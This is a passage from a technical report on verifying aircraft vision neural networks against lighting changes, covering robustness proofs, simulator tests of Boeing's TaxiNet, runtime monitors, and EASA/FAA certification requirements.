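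They did verify one combination, rotation of up to 2 degrees with shear of up to 2%, on small photographs. The network classified 68.5% of the images correctly. The piecewise method proved 66.0% robust, taking 205 seconds per image, while DeepG had proved 54.2%. Most of the improvement came from a stronger verifier, since plain straight-line limits reached 65.0% with it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends such combinations to pictures in which several objects change in different ways, for networks that steer a system from camera images.

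In the studies described here, the only proofs for aircraft that cover a combined change are for brightness and noise together on the Airbus classifier. No published study appears to have proved an aircraft network robust to changes of light combined with camera motion.

Computing time need not rule out a combined check for a small classifier. Super-DeepG's fastest setting took 1.9 seconds per small photograph to check 20 one-degree pieces of rotation. Dividing contrast into ten slices would make 200 pieces, which would take about 19 seconds if the time grows in proportion. The runway classifier has a more basic problem, which is that at most 1% of its images could pass a test combining a one-degree rotation with any change of light, given the limits Durand and colleagues used. This is because a joint proof always includes a proof for motion alone.

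## What does a robustness proof say about real changes of light?

A robustness proof covers a range of changes in pixel values, such as a gain of up to 5%. Photographers measure changes of light in stops, where one stop doubles or halves the amount of light. Converting the range into stops shows how much of the outdoor variation in light the proof covers.

### From pixel values to stops

With the common tone curve (exponent 1/2.2), doubling the light multiplies every stored value by 1.37, as noted earlier. A change of s stops multiplies it by

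$$g = 2^{s/2.2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 2.2\,\log_2 g$$

The table converts three gain ranges from the studies described earlier.

| Gain range | Where researchers tested it | Change in light | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.01 | Parked aircraft, Luo and Liu | −2% to +2% | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | Boeing's landing network | −11% to +11% | −0.16 to +0.15 |
| 0.5 to 2 | VGG-19, by enumeration | 0.22 to 4.6 times | −2.2 to +2.2 |

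The conversion assumes that no pixel clips, that the camera's exposure settings stay fixed, that no later program rescales the image and that stored values follow a pure power curve. The standard sRGB curve is linear near black, so doubling the light there doubles the stored value. If the camera stores raw sensor values, a 5% gain is only 0.07 stop.

With a logarithmic curve, a change of exposure becomes a brightness shift. If the scale from 0 to 1 covers 12 stops, Boeing's brightness range of ±0.05 corresponds to an exposure change of 0.6 stop in either direction. A brightness proof for such a camera can therefore cover four times as many stops as a gain proof of the same size covers in another camera.

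The Airbus classifier's results can't be converted into stops, because the contrast changes it was tested on scale pixel values around a reference value of 0.2585. One extra stop on the power curve equals a contrast factor of 1.37 together with a brightness shift of 0.37 × 0.2585 = 0.096. Elboher and colleagues tested ranges that extend well beyond both numbers, but they never varied contrast and brightness together, so their proofs cover no change of exposure, however small.

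Outdoor light changes by far more than 0.15 stop. When the sun sinks from 60 to 10 degrees above the horizon, the direct light on a flat runway falls by a factor of five, or 2.3 stops, from the change in angle alone, and the longer path through the air weakens it further. Full sunlight gives roughly 100,000 lux and an overcast sky often gives 10,000 or less, a difference of at least 3.3 stops.

Automatic exposure removes most of this variation, so the tested range is more fairly compared with the error that remains. A camera that adjusts in steps of a third of a stop, as many photographic cameras do, can be off by a sixth of a stop (0.17), which is just outside the range tested on Boeing's network. Published measurements of this error for aircraft cameras would settle the comparison, but none seem to exist.

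### What cameras do to the image

Automatic exposure can also introduce brightness changes, as in the earlier example of a bright cloud that fills half the frame. If the cloud is four times as bright as the ground, the average light rises by a factor of 2.5. A camera that keeps this average constant cuts the exposure by 1.3 stops, which lowers the runway's stored values by 34%. Cameras also need several frames to adjust, so an aircraft that flies out of a cloud's shadow may briefly record overexposed images.

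Many cameras apply local tone mapping, which brightens dark areas and darkens bright ones. The gain at a pixel then depends on the pixels around it, so no single contrast factor describes the result. A bias field may fit in smooth areas but not near edges, where tone mapping often leaves halos.

Processing can help as well. One taxiing network, described below, receives images that a program has shifted so that their average is 0.5:

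$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \bar{x} + 0.5$$

A brightness shift raises each pixel x_i and the average x̄ by the same amount, so the correction cancels it and a proof of robustness to brightness would be trivial here. A gain becomes a contrast change around 0.5. But the correction spreads a local change over the whole image. If a shadow covers a quarter of the image and darkens that quarter by 0.4, the average falls by 0.1 and every pixel outside the shadow becomes 0.1 brighter.

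### Who chooses the ranges?

The researchers in the aircraft studies chose the ranges themselves, apparently without measuring the light. There is little to guide a better choice. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model mathematically the wide variety of real images a system might meet.

For a single viewpoint, an engineer could measure the ranges. A fixed camera beside a taxiway would record the same scene through the day and across the seasons. For each pair of frames x and x', the engineer would find the contrast factor c and shift b that fit best:

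$$x'_i = c\,x_i + b + n_i$$

The spread of c and b gives the ranges to verify, and the leftover differences n_i are the part of the change that the formula misses. If the verifier also allows noise as large as the largest n_i, the permitted set contains every recorded frame.

This would probably make the proofs much harder to obtain. With leftovers of 0.05 and brightness shifts of up to 0.3, the Airbus classifier was provably robust on only 100 of 1,097 images, and a shadow can easily leave differences larger than 0.05. The ranges would also reflect only the conditions recorded, so footage from May to September would miss the low noon sun of winter.

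### Searching a flight simulator

An engineer can move the sun and clouds in a simulator to test the whole system without a formula for how the light changes. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes such tests of TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway's centreline. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller converts the estimates into a steering angle. Boeing requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

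Each simulated run lasted 30 seconds. A program randomly chose the start position, the heading, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types and the amount of rain. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m off the centreline, a run passed if the aircraft came within 1.5 m of the line in the first ten seconds and then stayed within that distance. Of more than 4,000 runs, 55.2% passed, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

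TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but failed consistently in the dim light of early morning. It also did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, when the picture was bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the swings in afternoon performance disappeared. Brightness could not be the cause of the poor afternoon performance, because the network did very well at noon, the brightest hour.

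Dark stratus clouds made TaxiNet much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm, because they hid the aircraft's shadow in the afternoon. Ranges of brightness and contrast can't reproduce this effect, so a proof over them would have missed the afternoon failures. A layer that darkens a fixed outline, as suggested earlier for cloud shadows, could represent the aircraft's shadow, but each position of the sun would need a separate query.

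When Fremont and colleagues fed the controller the true offset and heading in the failed cases, the aircraft passed every time, so all the failures came from the network. Retraining the network on images from the same random mix of hours and weather raised the pass rate to 82%. Spreading the training conditions more evenly raised it to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%. Adding images of a runway intersection, where the markings disappear, raised the pass rate to 86%. They call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and the prototype was never intended for service.

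The starts were deliberately difficult, so 45% isn't the failure rate in ordinary taxiing. The results also depend on how the simulator draws light and weather. For example, it seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%.

Random runs can support a statistical estimate. With 4,000 runs, the sampling error of the pass rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs with no failures. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) estimates the probability that a taxiing aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline, using simulated clear and overcast skies and hours from 7:30 am to 2 pm. Such an estimate applies only to the simulated mix of conditions. A simulation limited to those hours, for example, would have missed the hour after 2 pm when TaxiNet performed poorly.

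### Is it worth verifying simple changes?

TaxiNet's shadow is the best evidence that brightness and contrast proofs establish the wrong property. Paterson and colleagues also report that robustness to one natural change doesn't imply robustness to another. Of their six traffic-sign networks, one withstood haze fairly well but performed poorly under increased contrast. The network with the highest accuracy on clear images became less accurate than another once the haze density passed about 0.7.

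A network can also be robust on an image merely because the correct label is the one it gives by default. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on the classification of one of the seven speed signs, because two of the networks assign that sign's label to an image of pure haze. For images of this sign, a verifier could correctly report robustness even to haze dense enough to hide the sign. Something similar may explain why 241 images in the Airbus study withstood contrast changes that turn any picture almost plain grey. Running the classifier on a plain grey image would show its default class.

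A counterexample within a realistic range is a real failure, and finding one takes little effort. If a network fails when the exposure is off by 0.15 stop, an engineer doesn't need a simulator to know that it isn't ready. A proof also rules out one possible cause when the system fails for another reason. Fremont and colleagues had to rule out a cause by comparing hours of the day.

But such a proof is a necessary check only if a working system has to meet the condition being proved. A working system doesn't have to meet the one-pixel condition used for Boeing's network, because a harmless near tie can violate it. The check would be a sensible early filter if the tolerance were set in metres and the ranges came from measured exposure errors. Even then, the share of images proved robust would be a poor estimate of how often the system works, because the proof doesn't cover the changes that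 made TaxiNet fail.

### Verifying with generated images

A verifier can use a second network to generate the image for any position of the aircraft, instead of altering a recorded image. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) built such a generator for a taxiing network that receives 8 × 16 pixels, shifted to an average of 0.5 as described above. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128: offset, heading and two numbers for variations such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

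The proof covers the aircraft's movement over time. Katz and colleagues divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could produce, and the equations of motion then gave all the cells the aircraft could reach next. When the aircraft started on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable positions shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre. When it started near the edge and pointed outwards, the analysis could not rule out that it would leave the runway.

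The guarantee holds only for images the generator can produce. As a check, Katz and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make, on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. A distance of 1 spread evenly over 128 pixels is 0.09 per pixel, or about 23 grey levels. An image at that distance is outside the proof unless the verifier also allows noise of that size. The group left this noise to later work, along with other weather and times of day.

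Working cell by cell also overestimates where the aircraft can go, because each step starts from whole cells instead of the exact set of positions. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce this error by combining several steps of image generation, control and motion into one network and verifying them together. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of positions was 175% larger than theirs.

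*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) generates images from camera geometry, without training, by writing a landing aircraft's camera as a ReLU network. Perspective involves a division, which ReLUs can't reproduce exactly, so the paper describes the aircraft's position by the points where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. A pixel is then white if the line between these points crosses one of its four sides, and ReLUs can test that exactly.

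This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for two edges in a 16 × 16 pixel image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible states into 4,096 regions, and verifying each one took 76 seconds on average. At that rate, verifying all of them would take about three and a half days.

Unlike a learned generator, this model can't leave out a position by accident, but it doesn't represent lighting. Every pixel is black or white, and the runway edges are always visible. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method can't include image noise either.

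*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the idea to flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings, and proves a limit on the error in the camera's estimated position and orientation. The guarantee requires that the whole object is in view and that no more than a set amount of the black-and-white image is wrong. Late in an approach, the nearest runway corners leave the picture, so the first condition fails for the runway as a whole. The second condition depends on how the step that produces the black-and-white image handles changes of light, and a shadow edge across a marking could flip many pixels at once.

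### From one frame to a whole flight

At 70 m/s, the last 3 km of an approach take 43 seconds, or about 430 frames at ten frames a second. Each frame would need its own proof, because a new frame almost never differs from a recorded image by the same amount at every pixel. Proofs on recorded images therefore only sample how a network behaves, much as tests do, although each proof covers a whole range of changes to an image.

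How much a wrong frame matters depends on the frames around it. The controller in the study by Katz and colleagues sets the steering angle in degrees to

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

where p is the estimated offset in metres and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose the network places the aircraft 2 m too far to the right in every frame. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft then taxis 2 m to the left of the centreline for as long as the error lasts. A constant heading error of 5 degrees moves it 3 m.

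At 5 m/s and ten frames a second, a 2 m error that changes sign with every frame turns the aircraft by about 0.15 degrees in one frame and back in the next. The aircraft therefore strays only about a centimetre from the centreline.

Errors caused by light tend to persist, because the sun and the shadows hardly move in 30 seconds. Averaging over frames removes flicker from sensor noise but not these errors. Because the errors persist, multiplying the failure rates of single frames doesn't give the probability that they all fail. If one frame in a hundred fails and the failures are independent, ten failures in a row are practically impossible, but if one taxi run in a hundred has a confusing shadow, all of its frames may fail together.

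For this controller, it would be easy to turn a limit on the error in each frame into a limit on how far the aircraft strays over the whole run. In a linear approximation, an aircraft that starts on the centreline strays at most about 1.01 m from it if the offset error in each frame is no more than 1 m. It is harder to obtain an error limit that holds for every frame the aircraft could meet. The generated-image methods provide one for artificial images, and brightness or contrast proofs do so only around each recorded image.

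### Checks during the flight

Since no proof covers every frame, developers also add programs that check the network's output during operation. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level for each landing image. The true position error exceeds this level only with a stated small probability, even if one keypoint is badly wrong and Valentin and colleagues' consistency check has missed it. If the protection level is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable and the crew use other instruments.

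For each direction, the protection level is

$$PL = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

In the first term, λ is the largest mismatch between keypoints that the check could plausibly miss, and g is the greatest position error that a faulty keypoint can cause per unit of mismatch. The second term covers ordinary keypoint noise. In it, σ is the standard deviation in position that this noise causes, and k is about 4.6 for the chosen level of risk.

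In a simulation with four runway corners, one pixel of noise and a distance of 2 km, the protection level along the runway exceeded 700 m. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the level fell below 140 m. At 1 km, increasing the number of keypoints from 4 to 20 also reduced the level, from over 400 m to roughly 32 m.

The method doesn't need a formula for the light, but changes of light can violate its assumptions. It relies on the network's estimate of its keypoint noise. If fog doubles the true noise and the estimate stays the same, the limit of 4.6 estimated standard deviations equals only 2.3 true ones, and ordinary noise exceeds it about 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 200,000.

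The method also assumes that keypoints fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues have not yet calibrated this figure on real predictions. Under these assumptions, two of the four corners would fail together in about 6 of 100 million images. But a shadow or glare can affect neighbouring corners at once. If one fault in ten involved a second corner, double faults would occur in about 4 of 100,000 images, four times the total risk the system allows. With only four corners, the method can't monitor double faults while also estimating the orientation.

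Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how errors are distributed. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use it to enlarge the box that a detector draws around the runway, so that the next stage doesn't lose a corner. They measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short on images with known runway positions. They then move each side outwards by a distance that was enough in all but a fraction α/4 of those images, so that the box encloses the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α.

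With α = 0.3, the target was for 70% of the enlarged boxes to enclose the runway completely, and 74% to 77% did. The sides moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average. This was a large improvement, because the original boxes overlapped the runway well but hardly ever enclosed it completely. However, a 70% target still allows three runways in ten to extend beyond the box. A target of 99.999% would need at least 400,000 calibration images, nearly four times the number in the whole LARD 2.0 collection.

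The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that new images must come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images. The guarantee also holds only on average over that mix. If 90% of the images show daylight and 10% show dusk, a detector can reach 70% overall with 76% in daylight and 16% at dusk. For an aircraft that arrives at dusk, the 16% rate applies throughout the approach. Calibrating separately for each kind of light would fix this, if there are enough images of each.

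*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of monitor on runway detection. Some discard outputs with high estimated uncertainty, and others look for inconsistencies, such as a bounding box with an implausible shape or an object that flickers from frame to frame. A steady shadow can produce the same error in every frame, which a check for flicker would miss.

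A monitor could also read the camera's exposure time and gain and reject light levels outside the tested range. That would catch the dim mornings on which TaxiNet failed, but it would probably miss the afternoon failures, because the shadow appeared in bright, well-exposed pictures.

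## What would certification of such a model require?

Before an aircraft with a vision system can enter service, a regulator such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that conventional certification connects every software function to a written requirement and to tests that show it works. A network that learned from example images has no line of code for finding a runway corner in shade, so regulators are working out what other evidence they could accept.

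### Which rules are binding?

Vision systems already have to meet the general safety requirements for aircraft equipment. For large aeroplanes, EASA's certification specification CS-25 limits how often equipment may fail, depending on how severe the consequences are. These requirements also apply to neural networks, but applicants have no agreed way to show that a network complies.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it gives no figure for how much change in brightness a runway detector has to withstand. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139 (EASA, 2026). Under this amendment, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

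EASA is preparing the aviation rules in a project called RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and changes to the rules for individual branches of aviation. For a landing system, the most important branch is initial airworthiness, which covers the approval of new designs.

The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to each branch. EASA planned it for 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). By autumn, neither the second proposal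 nor a final decision on the first seems to have appeared.

Until then, the most detailed text is EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can act by themselves under a person's oversight. A display that shows pilots their position relative to the runway would be Level 1, and a system that steers the landing while the pilot watches would be Level 2. EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 in June that adds Level 3, in which the person may be remote or absent.

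EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but its concept papers can still affect individual projects. When existing specifications don't cover a new feature, EASA can write a special condition, which binds the applicant for that project. In its AI Roadmap of May 2023, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* lists guarantees of robustness among the main challenges.

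In its July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Robustness proofs suit only fixed networks, because each proof applies to one set of weights. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA also belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal. This involvement may help keep the two regulators' requirements similar.

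Industry is writing its own standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. EASA planned to draw on this work for details of how to comply, and in March 2024 described the standard as still in preparation.

| Text | Status | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 108 | Law | Indirect, through future aviation rules |
| CS-25 | Adopted specification | Binding once it is part of a project's certification basis |
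| Special condition | Written for one project | Binding for that project |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Shows what EASA is likely to ask |
| Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft | None yet |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | None yet |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard | Voluntary unless a regulator accepts it |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | None |

### What EASA asks about light

An applicant has to start by defining the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this domain crucial because it guides the choice of training data and supports much of the developer's later argument. For a runway detector, the domain might specify ranges for the sun's height, cloud, visibility, runway direction and distance.

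In the Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants to show that the test images cover the whole domain and that they have evaluated the network on every pair of parameters. Suppose a domain has five parameters, each divided into seven bands. There are 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations, but 49 well-chosen images can include every pair of bands. Those images include at most one in seven of the combinations of three bands.

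Boeing's TaxiNet shows why testing combinations of three conditions can matter. Its afternoon failures under a clear sky depended on the hour and the cloud cover, so a test set covering every pair of conditions would have included that combination. But whether the aircraft's shadow enters the picture also depends on the runway's direction. If the set included 2 pm with a clear sky only on a runway where the shadow falls out of view, testers would miss the failure.

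EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions, including fog and snow. The applicant has to check stability across the whole domain. Local robustness, as used in this field, overlaps with both, because a brightness shift of a few grey levels is an ordinary fluctuation while dense haze is an adverse condition. EASA uses "verification" for any check, including tests, so an applicant could meet many of the objectives without a mathematical proof.

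EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says they currently appear "limited to local evaluations". The proofs in the aircraft studies are local too. EASA suggests using a verifier to find counterexamples, then retraining the network with them added to the training data. This may improve the network, but it changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply. If a verifier proved robustness for 16 of 20 images and found counterexamples for the other four, all 20 would need new proofs after retraining. The four counterexamples would also no longer be independent evidence, because the network would have been trained on them.

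A proof can't meet the objective on the stability of the learning process, which covers what happens if an engineer removes some training images, changes a few labels or starts from different random weights. Two networks trained in almost the same way can have similar accuracy and still fail on different images, and a proof about one doesn't apply to the other.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to produce their outputs in a way that can be scrutinized. A robustness proof only partly meets this demand, because it guarantees that a keypoint stays in place when the light changes but doesn't explain why the network put it there.

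### The joint studies with Daedalean and Collins Aerospace

Several of EASA's objectives grew out of CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), a 2020 study with Daedalean. Its example was a visual landing guidance system, and a later study continued the work with traffic detection. In the usual V-shaped development process, engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. According to EASA's follow-up report, CoDANN turned the V into a W by adding a second descent and ascent for data and training.

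In the first half of the W-shaped development process, engineers collect data, train the network and check the result. In the second half, they convert the trained network into a program for the aircraft's computer and check it again. Nearly all the proofs in the published aircraft studies apply to the first half.

ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, addressed proofs directly, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. One property it considered was local robustness, meaning that small input changes shouldn't alter the estimate much. Another was monotonicity, meaning that the estimate should move in the expected direction when a sensor shows more wear.

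Collins also supplied the benchmark on component life that α,β-CROWN solved completely in the verification competition. This is encouraging, but those networks process sensor readings, not camera images. A sensor reading has a direct physical meaning, so an engineer can say whether the estimate of component life should rise or fall when the reading changes, whereas no such rule links the brightness of a single pixel to the position of a runway.

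### From hazard to keypoint tolerance

These objectives would apply, for example, to a 16-keypoint detector like Boeing's that guides an airliner to land in daylight. The most serious hazard is a wrong position that nobody notices. If the system instead reports that it can't determine the position, the crew can use another instrument or go around.

CS-25 and its guidance set a maximum average probability for each failure severity. The last column of the table shows how many failure-free landings would be needed to demonstrate that probability by testing alone, at 95% confidence. It assumes two-hour flights with one landing each.

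| Severity | Possible consequence | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much higher workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion |

The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so 1.5 billion landings would take them almost 40 years.

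Engineers don't usually assign failure rates to ordinary software. Software fails because of design errors rather than wear, so certification relies on how rigorously engineers develop and check the code. Neural networks fit this approach poorly because they make mistakes even when the code runs the trained network correctly. EASA therefore asks applicants to use the network's measured performance in the system's safety assessment.

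The limits apply to the failure of the whole system, so other equipment can lower the reliability required of the network. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 10,000, and a separate monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs once in ten million landings, which would meet the limit for a hazardous failure. An engineer would need about 30,000 failure-free landings to support the one-in-10,000 rate for the network. But if a shadow that misleads the network also misleads the monitor one time in ten, the combined rate is a hundred times higher and exceeds the limit.

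The next step is to decide how large an error the landing can tolerate. The runway in the earlier keypoint example is 45 m wide and appears 20 pixels wide at a distance of 1,000 m, so each pixel corresponds to 2.25 m sideways. If the safety assessment permits an error of 9 m sideways and 100 m in distance at this point, all the keypoints could shift by four pixels in the same direction.

Distance requires much more precision. If the system calculates distance from the apparent width w alone, then

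$$\text{distance} = \frac{20{,}000}{w} \le 1{,}100 \text{ m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \ge 18.2 \text{ pixels}$$

Each side of the runway can therefore shift inwards by only 0.9 pixels. Keypoints that always fall on whole pixels can be half a pixel off before the light changes, which leaves 0.4 pixels for any shift caused by the lighting. So requiring that no keypoint move by even one pixel is reasonable in this example, although it looked too strict when judged by sideways error.

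The engineer could loosen this tolerance by using an image with four times as many pixels along each side. The runway would then be 80 pixels wide, and a keypoint could move by up to three pixels. However, the network would process 16 times as many pixels, which would probably make it much harder to verify. The engineer could instead take the distance from a different instrument and use the camera only for the sideways position.

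PnP uses all the keypoints and all six parts of the camera's pose. The work on parked aircraft showed that a linear approximation of PnP can accept keypoint errors that push the position error past its tolerance. A certification argument therefore needs either a sound limit on the position error from PnP itself or a safety factor that the applicant can justify.

The engineer then has to set the lighting ranges, preferably from measurements with the aircraft's own camera, and prove that the keypoints stay within tolerance. The proof starts by checking that the network locates the runway correctly on each unaltered image, which the condition in the Boeing study doesn't cover.

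### What 20 proofs establish

Suppose an engineer draws 20 images at random from all those the system will meet, and a verifier proves the network robust on every one. If p is the true share of images on which it isn't robust, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest share that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Boeing's network passed on all 20 images for contrast changes of up to 0.5%. At 95% confidence, up to about 14% of images could still be non-robust.

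| Images, all proved robust | Largest non-robust share at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% |
| About 3 billion | 0.0000001% |

At one minute per proof, three billion proofs would take a single computer about 5,700 years. A large computing centre could shorten this, but finding three billion independent images would be harder. The roughly 430 frames from the last 3 km of one approach show the same runway in nearly the same light, so they count as little more than one image. The LARD 2.0 collection has only 110,000 images, and many of them come from the same airports.

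If the images are sampled randomly from operation, ordinary tests give the same statistical limit without a verifier, because each frame already captures the lighting at the time it was taken. If the network is right on all 20 frames, its error rate on such frames is at most 14% at 95% confidence. The proofs don't reduce that limit, but they cover lighting changes that are missing from the recordings. This is useful if, for example, all the test flights took place around noon.

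Local proofs cannot establish a failure rate, however many there are, unless the images are sampled at random. For example, a network could memorise a million recorded images and answer correctly on those images and every version of them within the permitted range of brightness, but answer randomly on everything else. A verifier could correctly prove the network robust on all million images, and the network would still fail on almost every frame of a new flight.

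Converting the share of non-robust images into a failure rate also requires knowing how often each kind of light occurs. A non-robust image has at least one harmful variant, but that variant may be very rare. Suppose 14% of images are non-robust, and the harmful light occurs in one in 1,000 of those cases. The network then fails on about 0.014% of images. If the harmful light is an ordinary overcast sky, it could fail on several per cent. Verifiers determine only whether a harmful variant exists, so its frequency has to come from weather and flight records.

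EASA asks for another kind of statistical evidence, a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network may perform on new images than on those already tested. A simple version for n independent test images is

$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

at 95% confidence. The Airbus runway classifier got 14.7% of 1,342 test images wrong, so its true error would be at most 18.0%. Even this limit is optimistic, because Elboher and colleagues cut the images from flight recordings, and crops from the same flight aren't independent. It is still closer to what a safety assessment needs than a count of proofs, since it estimates how often the network is wrong in the conditions that the images represent.

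### The network on the aircraft's computer

Researchers usually verify a network in the form they trained. Before it can run on an aircraft, engineers convert it to another format, simplify it and often store its weights with fewer digits. Any of these steps can change its output slightly.

EASA asks applicants to show that the conversion has preserved the properties of the trained network, and expects that this will require specific methods such as formal proofs. A proof with a sufficient margin can survive the conversion. Suppose a verifier has shown that the highest value in a heatmap exceeds every other value by at least 0.02 for all permitted changes of light. If the conversion changes each value by at most 0.005, the margin is still at least

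$$0.02 - 2 \times 0.005 = 0.01$$

and the keypoint doesn't move. The limit of 0.005 has to hold for every permitted image, though, and a comparison on test images can't guarantee this. A proof that establishes only which value is highest, without a margin, gives no protection against even a tiny change.

Graphics processors run large vision networks quickly, but according to EASA, existing hardware guidance doesn't cover them, because their parts interfere with one another in complex ways and their timing can vary. An applicant could use a simpler chip, though the network would then probably have to be smaller.

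For brightness alone, engineers can avoid most of these problems by running every possible shift on the aircraft's own computer. With the 25 shifts in Boeing's brightness range, 1,000 images need only 25,000 runs, and the results include any effects of the conversion and the processor. If the applicant checks all the network's properties on the aircraft's computer, EASA doesn't require a separate analysis of the differences between that computer and the training computer.

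EASA also asks applicants to test the network with its actual sensors. A proof that starts from a stored image leaves out the lens, the automatic exposure and the tone curve, and an error in any of these can take the image outside the set of images the proof covers.

Later changes to the system can require new evidence. If an applicant moves an approved function to another airport, EASA expects new checks of the trained network's stability and robustness, because the range of conditions has changed. If only the computer changes, the evidence about the trained network can remain valid, but the applicant must recheck the converted network. A landing system meant for hundreds of airports would therefore need either a domain that covers them all or new evidence whenever the domain expands.

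The table shows how far current evidence supports each step of the argument for the runway keypoint detector.

| Step | Supported? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and permitted failure rate | Yes | Established method for other equipment |
| Tolerable position error | Yes, for a given aircraft | Standard engineering calculation |
| Keypoint tolerance | Partly | The linear formula for PnP sometimes accepts errors that are too large |
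| Lighting ranges | No | No published exposure measurements from aircraft cameras |
| Proofs on selected images | Partly | 16 of 20 images for Boeing's network at brightness shifts of ±0.05 |
| Coverage of the domain | No | LARD 2.0 shows only optimal weather |
| Network on its own hardware | No | No published proof for an aircraft vision network |
| Runtime monitoring | Partly | Simulations with an assumed rate of keypoint faults |

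More proofs on selected images would strengthen only one row of the table. The most urgent gaps are probably the lighting ranges and the coverage of the domain, because an engineer needs both to show that any set of proofs relates to the conditions of a real approach.

### Can a regulator trust the verifier?

DO-330, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-215, is aviation's established standard for judging software tools. An applicant has to qualify a tool when it replaces or automates a required check and nobody verifies its output. The standard has five tool qualification levels (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how critical the aircraft software is. Failure of level A software could contribute to a catastrophe, while failure of level D software could cause only minor problems.

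| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other checks | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

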